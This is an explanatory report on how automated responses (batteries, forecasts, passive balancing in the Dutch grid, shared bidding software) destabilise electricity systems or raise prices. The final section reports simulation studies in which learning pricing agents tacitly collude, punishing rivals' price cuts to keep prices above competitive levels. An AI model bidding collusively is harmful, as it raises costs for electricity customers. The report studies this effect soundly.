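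A 40 kWh battery with the best settings cut a single home's average electricity cost by more than a factor of four. But the batteries made demand on the grid more uneven. The homes' total load never exceeded twice its average without batteries, whereas with them the most likely totals were near zero and near the maximum. At a charging rate of 2 kW, that maximum is 2.5 kW per home, or five times average demand. Increasing battery size beyond a certain point made extreme peaks rarer but higher.

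The worst hours sometimes came after a long spell of high prices, not when power was cheapest. By then all the batteries were empty and set to charge even at high prices, so a modest fall in price started them all charging. If generation was still scarce, their charging would make the shortage worse.

The effect was this severe partly because Han and colleagues gave every home the same battery and settings, and the simulated price did not respond to what the homes bought. Real batteries differ, and a surge in buying would raise later prices. The factor of five is therefore best read as an upper limit for homes of this kind.

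Far fewer batteries can cause problems on local networks. *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (Van Cappellen and Groenewegen, 2025), a study for the Dutch network operators, modelled six neighbourhoods of 100 to 230 homes. It added electric cars and heat pumps to a third of the homes, and gave 10% of them a 5 kW battery that followed the 2023 national imbalance price.

| Over one year, across the six neighbourhoods | Homes drawing power | Homes feeding solar power in |
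|---|---|---|
| Increase in the highest peak | 11% to 18% | 12% to 38% |
| Quarter-hours with extra peak load | 9 to 20 | 32 to 155 |
| Longest unbroken spell | 1.5 hours | 1.75 hours |

The problem arises because the imbalance price is national, while the bottleneck is local. In most hours, national and local needs match. But the country can be short of power at noon in May while a particular street has too much solar, and batteries that discharge to relieve the national shortage then push more power into a local network that is already full. A transformer can usually survive a quarter of an hour of overload, but a fuse may not, and the network operators expect fuses to fail first.

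Local operators can plan for batteries that follow the day-ahead price because they know it hours in advance. The imbalance price appears only minutes after the event, so operators cannot foresee the peak. Van Cappellen and Groenewegen call their analysis exploratory and assume that all the batteries act at once. They also expect large batteries to take over much of the balancing, which may reduce the number of affected hours. However, home devices could respond to other short-term markets in the same way.

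### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast of demand can become wrong because people act on it. Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage grid partly according to each large customer's demand during the peak quarter-hour of system demand in each month from June to September. Until 2023, Britain based most of its equivalent charge on three half-hours of peak demand between November and February, known as Triads. Nobody knows for certain which periods count until afterwards, so large users predict them and cut consumption to avoid the charge. Their forecasts range from a consultant's emailed warning to a machine-learning model, and companies rarely disclose which they use.

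Suppose demand will be 79 GW at 16:00 and 80 GW at 17:00, and large users can together cut 3 GW for one hour.

| Where users cut | Demand at 16:00 | Demand at 17:00 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79 GW | 80 GW | 17:00 |
| All at 17:00 | 79 GW | 77 GW | 16:00 |
| All at 16:00 | 76 GW | 80 GW | 17:00 |
| 1 GW at 16:00, 2 GW at 17:00 | 78 GW | 78 GW | Both |

If everyone cuts demand at 17:00 because that is the forecast peak, the peak moves to 16:00. If the forecast is 16:00 and everyone cuts then, the peak stays at 17:00. Either forecast is wrong once everyone acts on it, however good the model. Splitting the cut between the two hours would lower the peak by 2 GW instead of 1 GW, but no company can arrange that alone. In practice, cautious users cut demand for several hours on many days, and on most of those days they lose production without any benefit.

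The cuts reduce demand on the system, but the existing grid still has to be paid for, so the charges that flexible factories avoid fall on customers who cannot cut. Britain moved most of the charge to fixed amounts in April 2023. This removed much of the incentive to predict the peak and avoid the charge, but also much of the reward for reducing peak demand. A 2025 Texas law required the state's regulator to review its charging method.

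Retail prices can create a similar loop. Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Flexible Demand*, simulated a market roughly the size of Finland's, with a peak of 12.6 GW. Each day, suppliers forecast their customers' demand from past consumption and bought power for the next day. The market set hourly prices from those forecasts. Flexible customers then moved their consumption to the cheap hours, leaving too little demand in the expensive hours and too much in the cheap ones. The grid operator had to correct both at a higher cost.

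In the simulation, a few flexible customers lowered the total cost, but once their share of customers passed a certain level, balancing costs rose steeply and cancelled the savings. Flexible customers still always paid less than inflexible ones, because everyone shared the balancing costs equally. Each household therefore had a reason to become flexible even when the result was worse for all of them.

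Kühnlenz and colleagues argue that better forecasting would help little at large scale, since customers choose after the supplier has committed itself and can always respond to the published price. Their simulated customers were simpler than real ones. Demand followed a smooth daily wave, which software could shift earlier or later. The simulation shows how the loop works, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of flexible customers would cause problems in a real market.

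### Identical settings

Devices can also act together because engineers gave them the same threshold. German connection rules of the 2000s told small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A frequency that high means generation exceeds demand, so the rule was sensible for a few rooftops. By 2011 it covered roughly 10 GW of solar panels. On a sunny day, a moderate surplus could have disconnected several times as much solar generation as the 3 GW of fast reserves across continental Europe could replace, turning the surplus into a severe shortage.

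No learning was involved, and the mass disconnection never happened. Germany changed its rules and in 2012 ordered the operators of local networks to retrofit more than 300,000 existing systems. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by

ΔP = 0.4 × P × (f − 50.2)

where P is the output when the frequency f passes the threshold. At 50.3 Hz, 10 GW of panels now give up 0.4 GW instead of all 10. Technicians gave some older inverters, which could only switch on or off, a range of different thresholds. Choosing varied settings at the factory would have cost almost nothing, whereas changing them later meant years of visits to people's roofs.

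Falling prices can also make solar plants cut output together, which came under scrutiny after the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Many Spanish solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed fell in proportion to their output. Absorbing reactive power helps to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rises when such plants cut output together.

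An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that excessive voltage caused plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. The panel listed several interacting factors, including rapid reductions in output, oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The Spanish government's inquiry also focused on voltage control. Neither investigation identified AI as a cause. Operators can adjust a plant's output to prices using a fixed rule or a telephone call, so a price-driven cut is not in itself evidence of learning software.

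### Spreading demand, and what it costs

The 10,000 cars need 210 MWh in total. If they have from midnight to 8 a.m. to charge, the lowest possible peak is 210 ÷ 8, or about 26 MW. The available remedies bring the peak closer to that figure, but they differ in cost.

| Method | Peak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts at midnight | 70 MW | None to the owner |
| Random delay of up to ten minutes | 70 MW | A short wait |
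| Five groups with cheap rates starting an hour apart | 42 MW | Unequal prices |
| A limit of 3.5 kW per charger | 35 MW | Charging takes six hours |
| One schedule for all the cars | 26 MW | Central control and data |

Varied prices are the mildest of the measures that lower the peak. With five groups, at most three of them charge at the same time. But neighbours then pay different prices at the same hour, and a driver who leaves at 5 a.m. may get a bad slot. The supplier also has to mix the groups within each street, because assigning them by postcode lowers the city's peak but leaves all the cars on each local transformer charging together.

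Prices can also respond to planned consumption before anyone uses the power. Li, Motoki and Zhang (2023), in *Socially Optimal Energy Usage via Adaptive Pricing*, studied a procedure in which the operator announces a price, users' software replies with a planned consumption x, and the operator revises the price:

pₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ)pₖ + βₖ g′(x)

Here g′(x) is the cost to the system of one more unit, and βₖ is a step size that shrinks with each round. Suppose g′(x) = x and users want 10 − p units at price p. If the operator sets the price to the new cost each time, a starting price of 0 leads to 10, then back to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the operator moves the price only halfway to the new cost, it goes to 5 and stays there. Real networks can have swings like those in the first case when a signal arrives late.

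Li and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the procedure settles on the lowest combined cost for users and the system, even when the users' software has learned its behaviour and nobody can write down its costs. One condition is that each price produces exactly one response. If the software rates several hours equally, the plans may jump between them. The method also needs several rounds of communication and users who then keep to their plans.

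Capacity limits act on the network's bottleneck, and they work even if the price is wrong. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) simulates washing machines that wait for low prices and then start together. When each machine also checks the local voltage before starting, the voltage drops are much smaller. The simulation uses a simple direct-current circuit, so it supports the principle more than any particular setting. Customers at the far end of a long cable, where the voltage is lowest, would probably have to wait most often.

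A limit that applies everywhere wastes flexibility, because most streets have spare capacity most of the time. Van Cappellen and Groenewegen therefore recommend voluntary agreements that restrict batteries and cars only near substations at risk, on roughly 20% of winter days. Households and the companies that control their devices would lose some trading income. If the network operator compensates them, everyone's network charges go up. Targeting also requires measurements, and by a rough estimate operators measure only 40% to 50% of the Dutch low-voltage network. Van Cappellen and Groenewegen expect that the network may still need a technical backstop that cuts power when the agreements fail.

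Central coordination gets the most out of the same equipment. Kühnlenz and colleagues tested it in their market by letting each supplier submit several possible daily demand profiles, from which the market chose one. European power exchanges already offer this type of order. The chosen profile fixed flexible demand in advance, so costs stayed low however many customers were flexible. To deliver the profile, the supplier usually has to control customers' devices or at least steer them closely.

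That control makes many homes depend on one piece of software. If a company schedules 10,000 chargers and an update sets them all to midnight, the 70 MW peak returns. Companies may control far more chargers than that. Britain wants 12 GW of flexible demand from consumers by 2030. According to Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation*, the government plans to require a licence for companies that send control signals to household chargers, heating and batteries.

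## Fast responses to imbalance prices and the Dutch power swings

A few home batteries that follow the imbalance price can overload the grid in a street, and solar parks, wind farms and large batteries that follow it can upset the national balance that the price is meant to protect. In 2024 the Dutch power system began to swing between surplus and shortage within minutes, by as much as 1 GW. The likely cause was passive balancing, in which companies deliberately deviate from their schedules to earn the imbalance price. The Dutch grid operator had encouraged this for years and still wants to keep it.

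### Why the grid operator publishes its balancing data

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, corrects imbalances largely with automatic reserves. Its control system sends the owners of these reserves a new instruction every few seconds, and the sum of these instructions is the balance delta. *Balance delta*, a public TenneT web page, shows this sum for the past half hour in one-minute snapshots, along with the prices of the reserves in use. The figures appear a few minutes late.

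A trader can use them to estimate the imbalance price before the quarter-hour ends. Suppose TenneT is calling on 300 MW of extra generation at €250 per megawatt-hour, and a company has an idle 40 MW battery. If the company discharges it for the remaining ten minutes, it delivers 6.7 MWh more than it scheduled and earns about €1,670, provided the price holds. TenneT also benefits, because it needs 40 MW less from its own reserves.

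Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, calls this arrangement very efficient because TenneT activates much less balancing energy when everybody can help. If publication stopped, TenneT would have to buy more reserves. That would tie up flexible plants and batteries that the country also needs to relieve congested lines and cover peak demand.

The regulator, ACM, supported the practice. In a decision on transparency in imbalance settlement, it added a definition of the balance delta to the grid code (ACM, 2022). In 2024, while preparing for the country's entry into European balancing platforms, ACM asked traders in its *Ontwerpbesluit deelname Europese platforms balanceringsenergie* whether they would have enough information to balance passively, and what else they needed.

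### Swings of 1 GW

The arrangement worked well while most of the responding units were slow. A gas-fired power station takes minutes to change its output, about as long as TenneT's reserves, which have five minutes to reach the requested power. Solar parks, wind farms and batteries can change their output in seconds.

Suppose the Netherlands has a surplus of 500 MW and the price for extra power has fallen below zero. Owners of 1,000 MW of solar and wind respond by switching off within a minute. This overshoots, turning the 500 MW surplus into a 500 MW shortage. TenneT's reserves, which are still reducing generation to deal with the original surplus, now have to reverse. A few minutes later the published figures show the shortage, and the solar and wind farms switch back on, which overshoots again and brings back the surplus.

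Netbeheer Nederland described this pattern to ACM on 26 March 2025, in a proposal to change the grid code. One chart shows the national imbalance swinging by 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00 one morning. Meter readings below it show four large grid users switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. Netbeheer Nederland argues that the weather is an unlikely explanation because the four users switched so closely together. TenneT mostly saw such behaviour when the price for reducing generation was low.

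A second chart shows how far the imbalance in each minute was from the average for its quarter of an hour. This difference rose from an average of about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of the rise may be seasonal, because the Netherlands has far more solar power in summer. But the 1 GW swings are far larger than either average.

The swings also changed what companies paid. Dutch surpluses and shortfalls normally settle at one price. When TenneT has to use both upward and downward reserves within a quarter of an hour, two prices can apply, a low one for companies with a surplus and a high one for companies with a shortfall. If these are −€20 and €250 per megawatt-hour, a company that delivered 3 MWh too much pays €60, and one that delivered 3 MWh too little pays €750. A trader who contributed to a swing can lose money this way, and so can a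 wind company that only made a forecasting error. Netbeheer Nederland reports that such quarter-hours became more common, reaching 75% of the total on extreme days, and that the gap between the two prices widened.

### The effect on European frequency

The Netherlands shares its frequency with the rest of continental Europe, so the Dutch swings affected the frequency across the continent. The continent's 3 GW of fast reserves are fully in use when the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from 50 Hz. If nothing else corrected a 1 GW imbalance, the frequency would move by about 0.07 Hz before those reserves covered it, more than the normal margin of 0.05 Hz. The real effect is smaller, because consumption also changes slightly with frequency and TenneT's own reserves start to respond. Even so, other European operators complained to TenneT repeatedly. TenneT warned in November 2024 that the swings put the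 stability of the entire continental grid at risk, and Netbeheer Nederland wrote that an extreme case could lead to an emergency.

ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 13,922 minutes outside the normal margin in continental Europe in 2025, compared with around 15,000 in each of the previous two years and about 11,000 in 2021 and 2022. The 2023 total exceeded the limit of 15,000 because of long-lasting deviations in the first half of that year, and ENTSO-E names Bulgaria and France as the largest contributors to those deviations. The improvement in 2025 followed TenneT's first measures, but the totals cover dozens of countries on one grid and do not isolate the Dutch share, so they cannot show whether those measures caused it.

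### Who or what was responding

Nobody has fully identified the controllers behind the swings. The four grid users in the chart account for some of the movement, and the trade associations for energy and storage companies said in early 2025 that it was still unclear which parties were contributing. TenneT can see a large user's power at the connection point, but not why it changes. A solar park may switch off because of the balance delta, because of an earlier trade, or to offset an error elsewhere in its owner's portfolio.

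The role of AI is therefore unknown, so the Dutch swings count as an observed effect of fast automated response but not of AI. A rule such as "switch off when the estimated price is below zero" needs no learning and would produce the same pattern if enough owners used it. A learned trading model might also produce it, or might learn to hold back because following everyone else loses money. Algorithmic trading is growing steadily in Dutch electricity markets, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel biedprijsladder* (2026), but the term covers fixed rules as well as learning systems.

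### Delay and overshoot

The age of the data matters as much as the speed of the units. Let x(t) be the national imbalance in minute t. Traders see it τ minutes late, and each minute they correct a share k of what they see. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

and the imbalance dies away only if

0 < k < 2cos(τπ/(2τ+1))

With no delay the upper limit is 2, so traders could correct for almost twice the actual imbalance each minute and the system would still settle. The limit falls to 1 at a delay of one minute, about 0.62 at two minutes and about 0.28 at five. For longer delays it is close to π/(2τ+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

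The limit falls because traders cannot yet see the effect of their own corrections. If their figures are five minutes old, they keep correcting for five minutes after the imbalance has gone. The table shows what happens when a 400 MW surplus appears in a balanced system.

| Age of the data | Share corrected each minute | First overshoot (shortage) | Next peak (surplus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.2 | 16 MW | Under 1 MW |
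| 2 minutes | 0.5 | 300 MW | 225 MW |
| 5 minutes | 0.2 | 240 MW | 138 MW |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 900 MW | 1,850 MW |

If traders keep correcting half the visible imbalance each minute, moving from two-minute to five-minute data makes the swing grow instead of fade. A longer delay helps only if it makes traders respond less. If their response also falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the first overshoot shrinks from 300 MW to 240 MW and the swing fades faster from peak to peak. The best result in the table comes from a small response to fresh data.

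The equation leaves out several features of the real market. Traders' units have limited capacity, so a swing cannot grow forever. Some traders estimate the present imbalance from the old figures, and the price they expect depends on the bids for reserves as well as on the imbalance. TenneT's reserves form a second loop that acts on the same imbalance. The equation explains why responding strongly to old data can make a swing grow, but nobody has measured k for the Dutch market.

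### Slower data and a proposed speed limit

TenneT's first measure, on 3 December 2024, was to raise the delay in publishing its data from about two minutes to five. It expected this temporary change to make traders respond less. A trader who learns about a shortage five minutes late has at most ten minutes left to earn that quarter-hour's price, and the shortage is more likely to have ended already.

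In February 2025 TenneT told the industry that the swings had become slightly smaller but were still outside the range it could manage well. This is consistent with traders having become more cautious, but not cautious enough. Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the delay, because it came in the darkest months, when solar parks have little output to switch off.

The second measure was a limit on how fast units could respond. Under the March 2025 proposal, any generator, battery or flexible consumer reacting to the balance delta would have been able to change its power by at most 20% of its capacity per minute, or by 100 MW per minute if it was larger than 500 MW. A 100 MW battery that can go from idle to full power in seconds would have taken five minutes. Units unable to slow down would have had to stop reacting to the published data. The limit would not have applied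 when a unit was following the grid operator's instructions or when a company was correcting its own schedule error.

TenneT chose 20% per minute because its automatic reserves must respond at least that fast. If the market moves faster than the reserves, they are always correcting an imbalance that has already changed, and they add to the next swing. Existing rules required larger new generators to be able to limit themselves to 20% per minute, but did not require them to switch the limit on. The rules also did not cover large power stations from before 27 April 2019, batteries or flexible consumers.

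TenneT had already asked companies repeatedly to ramp more slowly of their own accord. Several refused until the grid code required it, because their competitors might not slow down. A company that ramps slowly earns less from each shortage, and if everyone else keeps ramping fast, the swings continue.

### The industry's objections

Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, the associations of energy and storage companies, agreed that the swings were a problem and required action, but advised against the limit. Their main practical objection was that it would be hard to enforce, because it applied only to reactions to the balance delta and an outsider can hardly prove why a battery changed its output. TenneT replied that it was working with regional grid operators on monitoring.

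The associations also doubted that the limit was a lasting solution. They put the swings at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes and noted that solar, wind and storage capacity was growing quickly. If 5,000 MW of units respond at 20% per minute, they move 1,000 MW in the first minute. TenneT answered that it was a lasting solution because it matched the speed of the reserves. But both speeds are percentages of capacity, and the imbalance depends on megawatts. If TenneT had 500 MW of automatic reserves moving at the same 20%, they would supply only 100 MW in that minute. A ramp limit makes it easier for the reserves to keep up, but they can still fall behind if enough capacity responds.

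Energie-Nederland asked whether companies would slow themselves down, and so avoid overshoot, if they could see the balance in real time. TenneT agreed that this was right in principle, and the equation above is consistent with it, since removing the delay raises the limit on k to 2. But TenneT refused to publish in real time because companies might then create imbalances on purpose to profit from them. It preferred to consider smaller changes, such as updating every 30 seconds or switching publication off while the system was oscillating.

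Other options also had problems. A faster type of reserve could keep up with the fast-responding units, but it would take years to introduce and would not stop the oscillation completely. TenneT added that the very fast frequency response suggested by the associations does more to support the frequency than to restore the national balance. Given the complaints from abroad, TenneT also could not accept the swings as a normal part of a flexible power system.

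Groups representing large electricity users and renewable energy producers were more favourable to the limit. VEMW, which represents large users, supported it as long as it applied only to the balance delta. Few of its members took part in passive balancing, and some had cut back because the income no longer justified the effort. All sides agreed to evaluate the rule a year after it took effect, because six months would have covered only half the seasons.

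### The position in 2026

The rule never took effect because the grid operators withdrew the proposal on 15 January 2026, before ACM had decided on it. According to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), talks between ACM and TenneT had raised doubts about whether the rule could be implemented or enforced. ACM could not see how the operators would check whether a unit was reacting to the published data, the same objection the industry had raised a year earlier. The operators promised a broader proposal in 2026 with more attention to enforcement. A limit on every fast change, whatever the motive, would be easier to check but would also slow down companies that were correcting their own errors.

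A week later ACM ruled on the amount of reserves that TenneT must hold. Under ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026), in force since 1 March, TenneT calculates its needs partly from daily forecasts of errors in wind and solar output. Automatic reserves must also cover at least 99% of the differences between the imbalance in each minute and the average for its quarter of an hour, measured before the reserves act.

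That is essentially the quantity that rose from 40 to 60 MW. If all such differences grew by half, the minimum would also grow by half. Passive balancing reduces the energy that TenneT activates, but when it causes swings within the quarter-hour, it increases the fast reserve that has to stand ready. Grid users would then pay for reserves to offset swings that passive balancing caused.

Two-price settlement also remains available as a deterrent. It makes joining a swing expensive, but it also charges companies whose schedule errors were accidental. In the consultation draft of ENTSO-E's *TSOs’ Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology (ISHM)* (2026), European grid operators argue for keeping it and for more freedom to decide when it applies.

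### Two traders and one outage

The Dutch record shows swings but not the decisions behind them. Lips and Lens (2025) studied such decisions in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, using a simulation with the physical characteristics of the German grid. In the simulation, a power station fails and leaves the system 200 MW short. Two companies see the shortage, and each can respond with 150 MW or do nothing. If one responds, the shortage falls to 50 MW and that company profits. If both respond, their combined 300 MW creates a surplus of 100 MW and both lose money.

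Let g be the gain from responding alone and l the loss when both respond. There are two stable outcomes in which one company always responds and the other never does, but the two have no obvious way to agree on who gets the profitable role. The third equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each responds at random with probability p. A company is willing to randomise only if responding and staying out are worth the same to it:

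(1 − p)g − pl = 0, which gives p = g/(g + l)

The chance that both companies respond and overshoot is p². In one case, where the response starts ten minutes after the outage and the units ramp at 20% per minute, p is about 0.7, so the companies overshoot in about half of all games, even though each is doing the best it can given what the other does.

The gains and losses that Lips and Lens calculated for Dutch pricing give the following chances of overshoot in the mixed equilibrium.

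| Start of the response after the outage | Fast units (400% per minute) | Slower units (20% per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13% | 19% |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 35% | 50% |

Both of TenneT's measures look doubtful in this study. Responding later or ramping more slowly makes overshoot more likely, because companies lose less from a joint response and so have less reason to hold back. For units that ramp at 20% per minute, delaying the start from one minute to ten reduces the loss from 0.48 to 0.19 on the study's scale and raises the gain from 0.37 to 0.45.

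But the table shows only how often overshoot happens, not how large or sudden it is. TenneT wanted a speed limit so that its reserves could keep up with the market, and a slow overshoot is easier to correct than a fast one. With older data, some companies might also decide not to take part, whereas the game assumes that both companies are still interested and know what they stand to gain.

Lips and Lens also let the two simulated companies learn from experience. Each company updates its chance of responding based on what it earned in earlier rounds and, in some versions, what it would have earned with the other choice. In many runs, one company ended up responding almost always and the other rarely, which kept overshoot uncommon. But with some learning settings, the companies still overshot more than half the time. They had no reason to change, because the profitable rounds made up for the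 bad ones.

Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, and that better rules can reduce it but not remove it. Their game supports the first claim only for cases where the available response is larger than the imbalance, a condition they built into the game. If each company had 80 MW, both could respond to the same outage and still leave the system 40 MW short. Because the game has only two players, it also cannot show whether a larger market would be more stable, because random differences between companies average out, or less stable, because all of them read the same web page.

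### How much response is too much

The size of the response matters as well as its timing. After a 200 MW outage, the first 200 MW of response reduces the shortage. Anything beyond that creates a surplus, and a response of more than 400 MW leaves the system further out of balance than no response at all. A few large batteries could supply the extra 200 MW.

Losses may not drive traders out of the market in time. A trader compares the imbalance price with the cost of running its own battery. It does not count the wear on other plants or the additional reserves, so passive balancing could stay profitable after it has begun to raise everyone's costs, as flexible demand did in the simulated Finnish market.

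Averages over 15 minutes can also hide the swings. If a system has a surplus of 300 MW for the first half of a quarter-hour and a shortage of 300 MW for the second half, settlement data would show an average imbalance of zero, even though the reserves had to move by 600 MW. A researcher who tests passive balancing on quarter-hourly data will therefore tend to find the savings and miss the swings. The same applies to a trading company that trains its software on settled prices and volumes.

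Lips and Lens cite other research on Germany, by Röben (2022), which suggests that publishing near-real-time data there would lower the cost of reserves. This contradicts the game less than it seems to, because a few hundred megawatts of response may well be smaller than the imbalance in a power system as large as Germany's, while a joint response in the game always exceeds it. The effect depends on how much capacity responds to the same signal, relative to the imbalance and the reserves, and that ratio is changing as companies build more batteries.

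Sweden is considering whether to publish similar data. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) concludes from experience in other countries that both traders and grid operators can benefit, but warns of instability and overcorrection if the conditions are wrong. It adds that European platforms for sharing reserves may make local data harder to interpret. When a reserve in one country can correct an imbalance in another, the price a trader sees may reflect the balance in their own country less closely.

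Switzerland limits the size of the response. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026), a presentation for the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid, reports that about 60 trading groups may hold open positions up to set limits and that about 20 actively use them to support the system. Swissgrid sees a measurable benefit and considers the risk controllable, though it is assessing its own scheme. Limiting positions caps the total response whatever software the traders use, and settlement data can show whether a group exceeded its limit without anyone having to prove why. However, if those data are quarter-hour averages, a battery that reversed direction halfway through the period would appear to have done nothing.

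## Competing AI systems in electricity markets and dispatch

Passive balancers can lose money when they all respond at once, so each has a reason to hold back. Generators that bid against the same few rivals every day may also learn to hold back, which makes customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so or even communicating. Learning software does this readily in some simulations. Evidence from real electricity markets is thinner, and the best of it concerns batteries whose owners use the same bidding software.

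### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two companies each own a 400 MW gas plant that costs €60 per megawatt-hour to run. Demand is 400 MW, and a third company's older plant would supply power at €90. If the first two compete hard, the price falls to €60 and neither makes a profit. If both bid just under €90, they share the demand and each earns about €6,000 an hour. Either could then bid €89, supply the whole 400 MW and earn €11,600 an hour.

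Undercutting brings in an extra €5,600, once. If the other company responds by bidding €60 for the next n hours, the first loses the €6,000 it would have earned in each of them. With γ as the weight on later rewards, keeping the price high pays better when

5,600 < 6,000 × (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

For a one-hour response, γ has to exceed 0.93. For two hours, 0.59 is enough.

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, can find this pattern by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future profit it expects from bid a in situation s, where s records both companies' last bids. After each round it updates one entry:

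Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

At first both programs bid mostly at random. Undercutting a high bid raises profit in the same round, so prices tend to fall. At low prices a random high bid costs little, and now and then both programs bid high together, which gives that situation a high value in both tables. When one program then undercuts, the other is in a situation where low bids have earned it the most, so it bids low too. Several rounds of poor profit follow and, through the last term of the update, lower the first program's estimate for undercutting until it is below the estimate for staying high. By then random trials are rare and the low responses hardly ever occur, but they remain in the table and would follow any price cut. Economists call these low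 responses punishment, although each program is only maximising its own profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, are the starting point for most later work on this effect. In a simulated market with repeated price setting, their Q-learning programs consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. After a price cut, the programs charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to high ones. The result held with unequal costs, different numbers of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty. The usual measure of such an effect is

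Δ = (π − π_c) / (π_m − π_c)

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_c their profit under competition and π_m their profit if they acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. If the two gas plants averaged €4,500 an hour each, Δ would be 0.75. In the basic two-seller case of Calvano and colleagues it was about 0.85, and with four sellers it was still above one half.

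### Simulated electricity auctions

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for the same effect in a simulated electricity auction. Their seven-node grid had four generators of 35 to 42 MW, each run by a learning agent that used neural networks instead of a table. In every round, each agent chose how steeply its bids would rise above its true cost, then received its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the other agents' bids. The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three spreads of generating cost, and a grid with or without line limits.

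Prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. The agents kept prices above the competitive level even when demand was lowest, at 66 MW against 157 MW of generating capacity.

High prices on a congested grid may not result from collusion, because a generator can raise its price whatever the others do where a full transmission line keeps out competing supply. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three suspicious settings and tested them in three ways. They forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit and recorded how the others responded. They retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on future profit. They also let the generators take turns switching to the most profitable immediate bid, to see whether they all ended up worse off.

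In the two low-demand settings, all three tests pointed to collusion. After the forced change, the other agents cut their bids and later raised them again, and the cut reduced the first agent's profit. This response disappeared when the researchers removed the memory and the long horizon. In the third setting, with medium demand, none of the tests pointed to collusion, although prices were high there too.

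Removing memory stopped the punishment, but it did not systematically lower the bids. Much of the high price came from the congested lines, so preventing collusion would not have restored competitive prices. The two-out-of-three result is also weak evidence of how common collusion would be, because the researchers had picked the settings most likely to show it.

### Slow learning and scarcity

Holding 100,000 auctions would take almost a year in a market that clears every five minutes, and nearly three years in one that clears every 15 minutes. The simulated agents bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds and kept experimenting until about round 90,000, which would be very expensive with a real power station. Demand and costs stayed fixed in the simulation, but they change all the time in real markets. A company could train its software in a simulator first, but the software would then learn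 to respond to simulated rivals. During training, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents also used joint market information that real competitors would not share, although they bid separately afterwards.

The learning method also affects how much pricing algorithms collude. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods and finds more collusion with table-based Q-learning than with methods that use neural networks. A result for one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about the software a trading company runs.

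In a real market, a bid that reflects scarcity can look the same to an outsider as a collusive bid meant to keep the price up. A battery with one hour of charge left may not sell at €200 per megawatt-hour at 18:00 because its software forecasts €300 at 19:00. Waiting is a sensible use of limited energy, and it helps the grid if supply is tighter at 19:00.

Evidence from other industries has a similar weakness. A study of German petrol stations found that average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29% where only two stations competed. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that companies may introduce a better pricing model at the same time as a learning one, so a price rise after adoption need not come from collusion.

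### Automated battery bidding in Australia

Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country, holds an auction every five minutes. The owner of each generator or battery sets ten price bands the day before. Owners can then rebid, moving megawatts between the bands, until just before each auction, as long as they give a reason. Batteries rebid much more often than other plants, according to a consultation summarised by the law firm Ashurst (2026). Many owners use autobidders, programs that forecast prices and submit bids within limits the owner has set.

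Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, used public documents to match 42 large batteries to 11 software providers. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the batteries' total capacity. Batteries in the same region with the same provider tended to rebid at the same time, with a correlation of 0.35 in the later part of the data, compared with 0.04 for batteries with different providers. This does not establish collusion, because it makes sense for the bids of two batteries to change together when they are based on the same forecast.

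To separate the two explanations, Eschenbaum reran past evening auctions on an open-source copy of the market's dispatch software. In each rerun, one battery took some of the capacity it had priced above the market price and offered it at the market price instead. If the owner would have earned more this way, after allowing for the value of the stored energy, then holding back had cost that owner money. But it had helped other batteries, because extra supply would have lowered the price they received. Holding back makes sense only if

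owner's gain + λ × (change in profit of other owners' batteries on the same software) ≤ 0

where λ is the weight the bidding gives to those other owners. Suppose offering more would earn the owner $100 and cost the others $120. The owner's software should hold back only if λ is at least 0.83, and a program working purely for that owner has a λ of zero.

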